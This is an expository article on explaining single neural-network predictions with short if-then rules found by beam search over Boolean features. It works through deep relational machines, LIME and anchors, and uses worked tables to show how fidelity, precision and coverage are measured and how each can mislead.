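# Logical explanations of single neural-network predictions, found by beam search over Boolean features

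## What it means to explain one prediction with a rule

A logical explanation of a neural network's prediction is a short if-then rule that gives the same answer as the network on one particular input and on inputs like it. A neural network turns numbers describing an input into an answer through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the answers fit a set of examples. There are often thousands of weights or far more, and nobody can tell from them why the network gave a particular answer. To find a rule, a search program tries combinations of the input's true-or-false properties and keeps the few that match the network best.

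Suppose a network classes a molecule as carcinogenic, and a chemist asks why. Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2019), in *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, work through a case of this kind. Their network took 2,196 true-or-false properties as its input, and 397 of them were true of the molecule in question. It put the molecule in the carcinogenic class, which was correct. A list of 397 properties would not have helped the chemist much. The search returned five conditions:

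- the molecule contains a hydrogen atom of a certain type with a charge of at least 0.115;
- it contains a carbon atom of a certain type with a charge of at least −0.111;
- it has a non-aromatic six-membered ring that includes an atom other than carbon, and a positive result in the Ames test, which looks for mutations in bacteria;
- it has a negative result for Salmonella and a positive one in a test on mouse lymphoma cells;
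- it has that same positive mouse result, plus a positive result in one test for chromosome changes and a negative result in another.

The rule is that a molecule meeting all five conditions is carcinogenic. Its predictions matched the network's for this molecule and all the molecule's near neighbours in the training data. A domain expert who saw the rule also named the molecule's class correctly, though this test involved only one expert and one molecule.

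An explanation like this is *post-hoc*, meaning that it is made after training and doesn't change the network. Because the model that explains is separate from the one that predicts, the predictor can be unreadable, and the explainer doesn't have to predict well everywhere.

The search also needs only *black-box* access. It feeds inputs to the network and records the outputs without using the weights, so it works on any predictor that takes the same kind of input, not just neural networks.

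Finally, the explanation is *local*, meaning that it covers one input and its surroundings, whereas a *global* explanation would cover every input the network might receive. The two can differ a lot. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters across all inputs may not matter near a given one, and vice versa. A simple model fitted to imitate the network near one input is called a *local surrogate*, and the five-condition rule is an example.

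### And, or, not

A condition is a statement that is either true or false of an input. "A and B" is true only when both conditions are true. "A or B" is true when at least one of them is, including when both are. "Not A" is true when A is false. A *conjunction* is a set of conditions joined by "and". A *rule* puts conditions before the word "then" and an answer after it.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show how weighted sums turn into logic. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give one with three true-or-false inputs, A, B and C. Counting true as 1 and false as 0, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when

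1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

Three inputs allow eight combinations:

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

Either A or B is enough to pass the threshold when C is false, but both are needed when C is true. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)" holds. This formula is an exact global explanation of the neuron because it gives the right output in all eight rows.

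Explaining the output for a single row requires only a much shorter rule. For the row where A and B are true and C is false, "if A and B, then 1" is enough. Two rows satisfy this rule's conditions, and the output is 1 in both. The even shorter rule "if A, then 1" fits the same row but fails where A and C are true and B is false. The task is to find a conjunction with just enough conditions to exclude such failures.

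Srinivasan and colleagues build each single rule only from properties that are true of the input, joined by "and". The rule "If A and not C, then 1" would also be right wherever it applies, but it could be built only if somebody had supplied "C is absent" as a property in its own right. An "or" between two sets of conditions would take a second rule. These restrictions make the rules somewhat less expressive, but they keep the set of candidates simple, because each candidate is a selection from the properties that the input has.

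### From whole networks to single predictions

The first researchers to extract rules from neural networks, in the 1990s, mostly wanted to translate the entire network, as the full formula does for the neuron above. They ran into two problems.

One approach is to prove that a rule holds exactly for a network, as Thrun does in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. To test "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is *safe*", his method assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the answer is *unsafe*, then works out which values each unit in the network could take. If no set of values satisfies all the constraints, the rule is proved. To get general rules, the method starts from a single input and gradually widens the ranges as long as the rule can still be proved.

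Thrun applied this to a small network, with five hidden units, that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint positions would drive the arm into the table. Some of the rules were general, including one that set upper limits on just two joint angles and covered 17.1% of the arm's configurations. But the first ten rules together covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first thousand covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The rules became more specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and because that boundary is curved, no finite number of them could cover the whole space. Every rule was correct, but 10,000 are too many for a person to read, and Thrun concluded that "neural networks are their own best description".

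(Exact translation does have its uses when a computer is the reader. Shi and colleagues turn networks with true-or-false inputs into logical circuits, from which a program can work out how many inputs have to flip before the answer changes.)

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, gave up exactness for readability and sought one compact description of the whole network. Their program, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box, queries it without limit, and builds a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. They capped the trees at 15 questions, and the trees averaged between 9 and 12. On test data from four problems, tree and network agreed in 85.7% to 95.9% of cases, which is a good result for such small trees. But at the lowest figure, for a problem of recognising stretches of DNA, the two disagreed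 on about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree explains an answer that the network did not give. A user who cares about overall behaviour can perhaps accept that. It is a serious defect for the chemist with one molecule, because the tree and the network may disagree on that molecule.

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way around the dilemma. To explain a particular prediction, LIME fits a small linear model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the network's behaviour around that input. They acknowledged that an explanation faithful everywhere would also be faithful locally, but it was difficult to find one that people could still read.

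Two years later, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018, preprint) kept LIME's local approach but replaced the linear model with a logical rule. They saw the same two dangers in the older work, that an exact translation could be no easier to understand than the network and that an approximation could fail on some inputs. They expected both to get worse as networks grew deeper and took in more inputs, and they proposed "simply to drop the requirement" of translating the entire network. Logical rules suited their networks, called deep relational machines, because the inputs were already logically defined properties, and the rules could be written in terms of those same properties.

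Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, argue that rules covering whole sets of inputs make a network more interpretable than rules for individual samples. They attribute the failures of the 1990s to methods designed for small datasets and small networks, and they extract global rules from ResNet, a large image classifier. One of these rules links the answer "dog" to the presence of a nose, legs and ears.

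Global rule extraction has run into trouble again on molecules. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier global method, GraphTrail, on a dataset of mutagenic compounds. GraphTrail's formula agreed with the network 66% of the time, but that figure referred to abstract concepts inside the method. When GraphTrail turned those concepts into molecular fragments for chemists, none of the fragments was chemically valid or occurred in the data. LogicXGNN ties its rules to structures that do occur in the data, and it improves agreement by more than 20% on average when the test uses the final fragments. The case for local rules is therefore a practical one, and it could weaken as global extraction continues to improve.

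Local rules also have drawbacks. Each prediction needs a new search, and the separate rules do not add up to a description of the network. Another drawback, which Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, is statistical. An input may have so few near neighbours that many different rules fit them equally well, and the data alone are not enough to choose which rule to show.

### Why the network gave this answer, whether it is true, and what caused it

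The chemist's "why?" can mean at least three things. She may want to know why the network gave this answer, whether the molecule really is carcinogenic and why she should believe it, or what about the molecule causes cancer. A rule fitted to the network's answers addresses only the first question, but it is easily mistaken for an answer to the other two because it is stated in chemical terms and looks like a chemical finding.

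A rule explains even the network only partly, because black-box access shows which inputs go with which outputs but not the computation in between. Two networks that gave identical answers through completely different computations would receive identical rules. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, distinguish on this basis between post-hoc methods such as LIME and mechanistic interpretability, which attempts to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a network. From the five conditions, the chemist can learn when the network answers "carcinogenic" for molecules close to hers, but not how it computes that answer.

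A rule can match a wrong prediction as perfectly as a correct one, because the search fits the rule to the network's answers and never uses the true classes. On the carcinogenicity data, the networks that Srinivasan and colleagues trained were right about 68% of the time, yet the rules agreed with the networks at a rate of 0.99, measured over small neighbourhoods. A chemist might question the five-condition rule, which requires a positive Ames result and a negative Salmonella result, although the Ames test normally uses Salmonella bacteria. The two entries may come from different experiments, or one of them may be wrong, but the rule would match the network in either case.

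A faithful explanation of a bad prediction can still be useful, because it can give people grounds to reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

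The features in a rule can predict an outcome without causing it, as with snow in the wolf example and the mouse lymphoma test in the chemist's rule. The test detects mutations in cultured cells, and whatever produces those mutations may also produce tumours, in which case a positive result would be a useful sign of danger but not a cause of cancer. Srinivasan and colleagues list the absence of causality among the limitations of their approach. They write that to find causes, the explainer would have to test counterfactuals on the network, such as the same molecule without its six-membered ring, and the network's predictions for them would have to be accurate. They did not know how well their networks would handle inputs very different from the training data, and these altered molecules could easily be such inputs.

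## Boolean features as the vocabulary of an explanation

A search can only build rules from the features it is given. In the wolf and husky experiment, LIME could attribute the network's predictions to snow because the snowy parts of each picture were among its features. If the only features had been "pointed ears" and "grey fur", the best explanation would have been about ears or fur, and it might still have matched the network's predictions on many pictures. Sokol and Flach (2020) write in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of features "defines the question that the explanation answers".

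*Boolean features* are the true-or-false properties that a search combines. The *active features* are those that are true of the input being explained, such as the chemist's 397.

### Features written in logic

The chemist's network is a *deep relational machine* (DRM), a deep network whose inputs are Boolean features defined in first-order logic. First-order logic can describe objects and the relations between them, as in "there is a ring, and it is connected to another ring". It suits molecules, which differ in how many atoms they have and how the atoms connect, so they don't fit easily into a table with fixed columns. Lodhi introduced DRMs in 2013 and, according to the survey *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020), used them to predict how proteins fold and whether small molecules cause mutations.

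A puzzle that Michalski posed in 1983 shows how the features work. Some trains are eastbound and others westbound, and the task is to find a rule that separates them. Each train has several cars, which may be long or short, open or closed, and carry loads of different shapes. Somebody first supplies *background knowledge*, a set of definitions for predicates such as "x has car y" or "y is short". A feature joins predicates with "and", and it is true of a train if some car satisfies them all. Srinivasan and colleagues use four features in one example:

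- F1: the train has a short car;
- F2: the train has a closed car;
- F3: the train has a long car;
- F4: the train has a car that is both long and closed.

The first eastbound train has a short car, a closed car and a long car, but no car that is both long and closed. Its *feature vector*, the row of ones and zeros that the network receives, is (1, 1, 1, 0), so its active features are F1, F2 and F3. Any combination of one or more of these features can form the "if" part of a rule, which gives seven candidate rules. One is "if a train has a short car and a long car, it is eastbound".

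Describing trains by Boolean features can easily lose information. Srinivasan and colleagues start from the rule that a train is eastbound if it has a car that is both short and closed, and rewrite it as "F1 and F2". The two rules are not equivalent, because a train with a short open car and a long closed car satisfies F1 and F2 without having a short closed car. No conjunction of F1 to F4 expresses the original rule, so even an exhaustive search over them would miss it unless someone added "has a short closed car" as a feature.

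### Drawing features at random

Ideally, a DRM would take every possible feature as an input, and training would give the useless ones a weight of zero. There are usually far too many for that. Lodhi left the selection to a program for inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. Srinivasan and colleagues draw features at random instead, and their 2018 preprint sets out the procedure:

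1. Pick a training example at random, such as one of the trains.
2. Write the most specific description of it that the background knowledge and some limits on complexity allow. For a train, this would list its cars and everything known about each.
3. Pick a random part of this description, such as "has a car that is short and closed".
4. Keep that part as a feature unless it repeats an earlier one.
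5. Start again, and stop after at most 10,000 draws.

Because each feature is part of the description of a real example, the procedure never produces a contradictory feature such as "has a car that is both open and closed".

The program detects repeats using *clause subsumption*. One definition subsumes another if suitable replacements for its variables turn it into a part of the other. "Has a short car" subsumes "has a short closed car" because the longer definition includes all of its conditions. Two definitions that subsume each other mean the same thing. If they are also equally long, the program rejects the newer one, so "short and closed" and "closed and short" don't both become inputs.

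This test is quick but misses some repeats. The full carbon condition in the chemist's rule requires a carbon atom of type 22 with a charge *z* of at least −0.111, and a carbon atom of type 22 with charge *z*. Any atom that meets the first half also meets the second, so the second half adds nothing. If the program also drew the version without it, it would keep both versions because their lengths differ.

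Random drawing also means that a second run would use a somewhat different vocabulary, which could lead to a different rule for the same molecule. Srinivasan and colleagues planned to replace random drawing with sampling guided by an expert's view of which concepts matter.

### How large and how accurate the networks were

Srinivasan and colleagues tested DRMs on seven chemical datasets, each with a few hundred to a few thousand molecules. For the first three datasets below, the background knowledge defined general chemical concepts such as alcohols, ketones, nitro groups and aromatic rings. The other four come from a comparison of Alzheimer's drugs. These molecules share a template and differ only in what is attached to it, so the features describe properties of the attachments, such as size and polarity.

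The table gives the approximate number of inputs and the share of correct predictions. OptILP and Stat are earlier methods from the ILP literature.

| Dataset | Inputs | OptILP | Stat | Lodhi's DRM | DRM with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 7,100 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Carcinogenesis | 5,400 | 0.58 | 0.60 | – | 0.68 |
| DssTox (toxicity) | 200 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
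| Amine | 2,200 | 0.80 | 0.81 | – | 0.89 |
| Choline | 2,500 | 0.77 | 0.74 | – | 0.81 |
| Scop | 2,400 | 0.67 | 0.72 | – | 0.82 |
| Toxic | 2,300 | 0.87 | 0.84 | – | 0.93 |

The DRM with random features did best on six of the seven datasets, all but DssTox, where it had by far the fewest inputs. Its advantage over both OptILP and Stat was statistically significant across the datasets (p < 0.05), but four of them are closely related, and its lead on mutagenesis is well within the variation between test runs. The networks were tiny, with three or four hidden layers of 6 to 15 units each. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the logical features were necessary, since a deep network without them might have done as well.

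### Features added to tables, texts and images

In a DRM, the features are the network's real inputs, so a program can learn how the network treats a feature vector by feeding it in. An image classifier takes in pixels, and no single pixel corresponds to a feature such as "there is a bed". Such features are a description that somebody has added. To test a rule, a program has to turn each altered description back into pixels, and errors in this step carry over into the explanation.

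LIME works this way with texts and images. As *bLIMEy* (2019) describes it, LIME represents the input being explained as a row of ones, makes new rows by randomly changing some of the ones to zeros, and turns each new row back into an input for the network.

This is easiest with text. Each feature marks whether a word is present, and the program sets it to zero by deleting the word. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes this as a major advantage over images, where deletion needs an arbitrary convention. However, a set of words doesn't record their order, so it can't distinguish "not good, just cheap" from "good, not just cheap". Sokol and Flach recommend using groups of neighbouring words as features to recover some of this information.

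For tables, the usual approach is to cut each numerical column into intervals. A feature is then true of another row if that row's value lies in the same interval as the explained row's value. "High sugar content" is a more natural condition than "exactly 70 g of sugar per 100 g". But if the interval runs from 50 to 75 g and the network changes its answer at 60 g, no rule built from that interval can express the change. Turning the feature back into a number is also ambiguous, because a program must choose a value within the interval, and the network's answer may depend on the choice. Sokol and Flach argue that this adds needless randomness to explanations, and suggest using a decision tree to choose the cuts so that they follow the network's behaviour.

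Images are the hardest case because a classifier needs a value for every pixel. The usual features are *super-pixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and a program removes one by painting over it. Sokol and Flach show how much the choice of colour matters. Their classifier gave a photograph an 83% probability of being an Eskimo dog. Covering all but one of the patches with each patch's average colour lowered the probability only to 77%, while covering them with black lowered it to 9%. The average colours had left enough of the dog's outline for the network to recognise it. Black removes more, but it is a fair replacement only if the network doesn't associate black with any particular class.

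Super-pixels also may not match anything a person would name. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, instead use objects and parts that people have labelled, such as "bed" or "wall", and blur everything outside the chosen ones. This makes the conditions readable, but the network still has to make predictions on blurred pictures unlike those it normally sees. Vasu and colleagues hope to replace the blur with image-generating models that can erase an object convincingly.

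DRMs avoid masking, but they can still receive impossible inputs. Changing single entries in the first train's vector could produce (1, 1, 0, 1), which describes a train that has a long closed car but no long car. The network would still return an answer for it. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid such cases by testing their rules only on real molecules from the training data.

### Features found inside a network

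Some recent methods take their features from the network's own intermediate layers rather than adding a description from outside. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) use the last layer before the output of an image classifier. For one image, they find a set of neurons in that layer whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other neurons take. Dropping any neuron from the set would break the guarantee. These features are part of the network's computation, but they have no names. Hoarau and colleagues call them "concepts" but concede that they rarely match anything like "pointy ears", and they show the result to the user as a heatmap over the image.

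Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start with named concepts. They write captions that mention a concept, such as "harbour", and use CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, to turn the captions into a direction in CLIP's internal space. A learned mapping connects this space to the classifier's. They can then erase the concept from the classifier's internal representation of a single image and see whether the answer changes. For one correctly classified picture of a ship, the classifier kept its answer when they erased every concept except "harbour".

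In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start with the network's internal features and pick the few that are enough to reproduce a prediction. They set a threshold for each feature, which turns it into a true-or-false condition. To find out what a condition refers to, they remove regions of the image and accept a region only if removing it makes the condition false. They also found that features which are often active are not always selected, so a feature can be active without being much use for explaining the prediction.

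For tabular data, *XNNTab* (2025) builds the vocabulary into the network. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents internal activity using a set of features, only some of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a short rule about the table's columns, with 2.4 conditions on average. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so the explanation is part of the predictor instead of being fitted afterwards. To understand a single prediction, a user would have to inspect an average of 3 rules on one dataset and 19 on another.

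### What the features leave out

A rule can mention an absence only if somebody has supplied it as a feature, as with "not C" in the single neuron. If the network calls the first train eastbound partly because the train has no long closed car, the search will miss this unless "not F4" is in the vocabulary. Adding "not F4" would also help with the rule that "F1 and F2" failed to capture, because if a train has a closed car but no long closed car, its closed car must be short.

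The dataset records a negative *Salmonella* result as a fact about the molecule, so the negative result in the chemist's rule is not an exception. An untested molecule would have neither a positive nor a negative result.

Adding a negation for every feature would require a lot of computation. Exactly one of "F" and "not F" is true of any molecule, so the chemist's molecule would have 2,196 active features instead of 397. Many of the new ones would be trivial, such as the absence of some rare ring.

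Absence can matter in images too. For one of the networks Vasu and colleagues tested, showing only the objects in a rule raised the score for the predicted class slightly on average, to 1.03 times its value for the full picture. They explain that removing an object that strongly suggests another class can raise the score. Their rules can't express this, because a condition can only require that an object is present. Canizales and colleagues come closer, because a concept in their method can have negative strength. In another explanation for ship pictures, the answer changes when they erase "bay", which has positive strength, together with "countryside", which has negative strength. But negative strength describes the network's internal representation, and it doesn't establish that the photograph contains no countryside.

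When features are correlated, a rule may not show which of them the network relies on. Suppose every train near the explained one has both a short car and a closed car, or neither. A rule with F1 then fits exactly as well as a rule with F2, whichever the network relies on. Random drawing makes such overlaps likely because many features are pieces of the same descriptions. For example, two of the five conditions in the chemist's rule include the same positive mouse lymphoma result. She should therefore not conclude that a property missing from the rule had no influence on the network. An expert's ranking of concepts can help her choose which of two equivalent rules to show, but it reflects what the expert knows about chemistry, not what the network uses.

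Separating two correlated features requires changing one while holding the other fixed. This may be impossible with real molecules, and it is difficult even inside a network. Canizales and colleagues define erasure as removing one concept while leaving the strength of all the others unchanged, but they note that in practice the procedures may alter the others too. Erasing "harbour" might therefore also weaken "bay", and the effect measured for "harbour" would then include the effect of weakening "bay".

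Finally, a feature's name can be wrong. This is less of a danger in a DRM, where the name is the definition the program used to compute the input, but learned features get their names only after training. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to describe the autoencoder features that did best on a range of classification tasks. GPT-4o described the feature for telling whether a historical figure was male as "references to female individuals", which makes sense because a sign that someone is female answers the question equally well. But some of the other descriptions were incorrect, and some features that did well seemed unrelated to the meaning of their task. A rule built on such a feature could match the network perfectly and still mislead a reader who took its wording literally.

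## Fidelity and the neighbourhood on which it is measured

Whether a rule matches a network depends on which inputs they are compared on. A local explanation only has to match the network near the input being explained, so a program scores the rule on a *neighbourhood*, the set of inputs close enough to that input to count.

Srinivasan and colleagues measure closeness by *Hamming distance*, the number of features on which two inputs differ. The first train's row is (1, 1, 1, 0). A train with a short car and a closed car but no long car has the row (1, 1, 0, 0), so its distance from the first train is 1. The neighbourhood is the set of training examples within a chosen distance, 5 or 10 in their experiments. They avoid straight-line distance because it has known problems when there are many features. For rows of ones and zeros, though, straight-line distance is the square root of Hamming distance,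 so a matching cut-off would give the same neighbours.

*Fidelity* is the share of neighbours on which the rule and the network agree. They agree on a neighbour if it has the explained prediction and satisfies the rule, or if neither is true. Fidelity is calculated like accuracy, except that, as *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) explains, the network's predictions replace the true answers.

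### A neighbourhood of twelve

Suppose the explained input has three active features, A, B and C, and 12 neighbours. The network gives neighbours p1 to p6 the same prediction as the explained input, and n1 to n6 a different one.

| Neighbours | A | B | C | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 to p5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| p6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| n1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| n2, n3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
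| n4 to n6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

The rule "if A" is correct for p1 to p5, which have A and share the prediction, and for n2 to n6, which have neither. It is incorrect for p6 and n1. Its fidelity is therefore 10/12, or 0.83.

Two other measures look only at the neighbours that satisfy the rule. *Precision* is the share of them that have the explained prediction. *Coverage* is how large a part of the neighbourhood they make up. Six neighbours have A and five of those share the prediction, so "if A" has a precision of 5/6 and a coverage of 6/12. These are the figures for all seven possible rules:

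| Rule | Satisfied by | Fidelity | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1–p5, n1 | 10/12 | 5/6 | 6/12 |
| B | p1–p6, n1–n3 | 9/12 | 6/9 | 9/12 |
| C | p1–p6, n4–n6 | 9/12 | 6/9 | 9/12 |
| A and B | p1–p5, n1 | 10/12 | 5/6 | 6/12 |
| A and C | p1–p5 | 11/12 | 5/5 | 5/12 |
| B and C | p1–p6 | 12/12 | 6/6 | 6/12 |
| A, B and C | p1–p5 | 11/12 | 5/5 | 5/12 |

"A and C" has perfect precision, because all five neighbours that satisfy it share the prediction. Its fidelity is only 11/12, because p6 also shares the prediction but doesn't have A.

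### Why fidelity and precision differ

Strictly, an if-then rule applies only to inputs that meet its conditions, and precision is computed on those inputs alone. Fidelity also counts the neighbours that fail the conditions. It reads the rule as "if and only if", so the rule is taken to predict some other class for those neighbours.

Two rules can have the same fidelity but different precision. For the single neuron with inputs A, B and C, suppose all eight rows of its table count as neighbours. The rule "if A and B, then 1" is right in both rows where it applies but misses two other rows where the output is 1, so its precision is 1 and its fidelity is 6/8. The rule "if A, then 1" is wrong in one of the four rows where it applies and misses one other row where the output is 1, so its precision is 3/4 and its fidelity is also 6/8.

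The three measures are linked by simple arithmetic. If *u* is the share of neighbours with a different prediction, then

fidelity = u + coverage × (2 × precision − 1).

For "if A" this gives 6/12 + 6/12 × (10/6 − 1) = 10/12. By this formula, a precise rule gains fidelity by covering more neighbours, and a rule that no neighbour satisfies has a fidelity of *u*. If nine in ten neighbours have a different prediction from the explained input, such a rule scores 0.9 even though it covers only that input. Its precision is undefined because it covers no neighbours.

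Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, work out how far apart the measures can be. One of their examples is a loan applicant whose application a model approves. The explanation is that the applicant has a high enough income and a low enough ratio of debt to income. If 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions would get a different decision, the explanation has a *relevance error* of 0.02, which is one minus its precision. The *fidelity error* measures disagreement over the whole neighbourhood. In their setting every possible row of features belongs to the neighbourhood, but a row's weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−σ) for each feature that differs from the explained input. They prove that for an explanation with *k* features

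relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

They prove this for weighted sums of features, and the proof for a conjunction is short. The neighbours that satisfy the rule but have a different prediction are among those on which the rule and the network disagree, so 1 − precision is at most (1 − fidelity)/coverage. High fidelity therefore guarantees high precision only when the rule covers a good part of the neighbourhood. Each feature keeps its value in this neighbourhood with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a rule with *k* conditions has a coverage of 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and the bound multiplies 1 − fidelity by (1 + e^(−σ))^k. For five conditions, this factor is 32 if all rows have equal weight (σ = 0), about 4.8 if σ = 1, and about 1.3 if σ = 3.

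The two measures can also rank explanations differently in practice. In tests by Koriche and colleagues, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods but consistently had a higher relevance error. They attribute the lower fidelity error to LIME not having to reproduce the network's answer for the input being explained.

The chemist needs precision if she wants to know what the network will predict for another similar molecule that meets the five conditions, and fidelity if she wants to know whether molecules that fail a condition will get a different prediction. Rules called anchors are built for the first purpose. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced them, looks for the shortest rule with high precision. *MAnchors* (2025) describes the aim as finding the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, above a threshold.

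### The experiment on seven datasets

Srinivasan and colleagues measured fidelity on the same seven chemical datasets that they used to test the accuracy of their networks. They divided each dataset into ten parts and took each part in turn:

1. Train a network on the other nine parts.
2. Get the network's prediction for each molecule in the part left out.
3. Find the training molecules within distance 5 of that molecule, and get the network's predictions for them too.
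4. Use a beam search to look for conjunctions of active features with the highest fidelity on these neighbours. The beam width was 5, and the search returned the five best rules it found.
5. Average the fidelity over the molecules.

They also did this with a distance of 10. The table gives the average results, with neighbours and conditions rounded up to whole numbers.

| Dataset | Neighbours, distance 5 | Neighbours, distance 10 | Fidelity, distance 5 | Fidelity, distance 10 | Conditions, distance 5 | Conditions, distance 10 |
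|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 5 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Carcinogenesis | 3 | 27 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1 | 3 |
| DssTox | 19 | 83 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 3 | 4 |
| Amine | 9 | 23 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2 | 2 |
| Choline | 14 | 53 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 2 | 3 |
| Scop | 8 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 2 | 2 |
| Toxic | 12 | 42 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |

On average, rules with one to four conditions agreed with the network on 83% to 99% of neighbours, even though the networks had up to 7,100 inputs. Fidelity fell on every dataset when the neighbourhood grew. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that a small neighbourhood puts fewer constraints on a rule, so the rule can be both shorter and more faithful.

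The same distance is a larger share of the inputs on some datasets than on others. Five features are 2.5% of the roughly 200 inputs for DssTox, but only 0.07% of the inputs for mutagenesis. This may partly explain why DssTox had the most neighbours and needed the longest rules.

Some disagreements would remain even if the search were exhaustive, because the rules cannot mention absent features. If a neighbour has all the first train's active features and also a long closed car, and the network classifies it as westbound, every rule for "eastbound" will be wrong about it.

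### Scoring a rule on the neighbours used to find it

Srinivasan and colleagues say they want to estimate the probability that the rule and the network agree "on a randomly drawn instance", but their design doesn't quite do this. They leave out one part of the data so that the explained molecule is new to the network, but the neighbours come from the training data. They use the same neighbours to find the rule and to score it, and hold none back to check whether the rule also works on molecules the search hasn't used.

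This is a serious problem when there are few neighbours. The chemist's molecule has 397 active features. A neighbour within distance 5 lacks at most five of them, so with three neighbours, at least 382 features are true of all three and at most 15 can distinguish them. Suppose each neighbour lacks one active feature that the other two have. A rule can then exclude any combination of neighbours by requiring the feature that each excluded neighbour lacks. Some rule will therefore fit perfectly whatever the network predicts for the three neighbours, even if those predictions are random.

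Real neighbours may not differ so conveniently, and the real networks did not predict at random. Even so, a fidelity of 0.99 on the carcinogenesis data is weak evidence, because the average neighbourhood has only three molecules. The rules nearly always agree with the network on every molecule in the neighbourhood, but the score doesn't show how often they would agree on others.

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for methods that fit all their explanations to one limited set of real examples. It proves that the average error on new data is at most the error on the examples used for fitting plus a term that depends on the complexity of the explanations and how little the neighbourhoods overlap. Its measure of the lack of overlap runs from 1, when all neighbourhoods are the same, to √m, when none of the neighbourhoods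 of *m* examples overlap. Small neighbourhoods overlap less, so the guarantee gets weaker as they shrink. In experiments on regression datasets, the gap between the fit on old and new data shrank as neighbourhoods grew, but larger neighbourhoods are also harder to fit. The drop in fidelity between distance 5 and distance 10 could be due to less overfitting, to networks that are harder to describe over a wider area, or to both.

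Holding back some neighbours from the search would help separate these possibilities. This is hardly feasible with three neighbours, but at distance 10 the search could use half of the 53 neighbours in Choline or the 83 in DssTox, and the other half could provide the score. Similarly, in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) choose rules using training data and then measure precision and coverage on separate validation data. Their coverage is a share of the whole validation set, not of a neighbourhood, so it isn't comparable with the coverage in the 12-neighbour example.

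### Comparison with a constant guess

A fidelity of 0.87 sounds good, but if 83% of the neighbours have the same prediction, a program can get 0.83 by giving that answer every time. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, recommends reporting a score that takes this into account:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the explanation / disagreement of a reference guess).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the explanation is worse than the reference.

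Srinivasan and colleagues considered the objection. Their 2018 preprint gives only the fidelities, but their 2019 article adds the average ratio of positive to negative molecules in the neighbourhoods. They argue from these ratios that the neighbourhoods contain a mixture of classes, so it is not the case that "high-fidelity can simply be obtained by default". The next table uses the ratios to calculate how often a guess of the majority class would be right. On DssTox at distance 5, for example, there are 0.21 positives for every negative, so always guessing "negative" would be right for 1/1.21, or 0.83, of the neighbours.

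| Dataset | Majority guess, distance 5 | Fidelity, distance 5 | Skill, distance 5 | Majority guess, distance 10 | Fidelity, distance 10 | Skill, distance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenesis | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| DssTox | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
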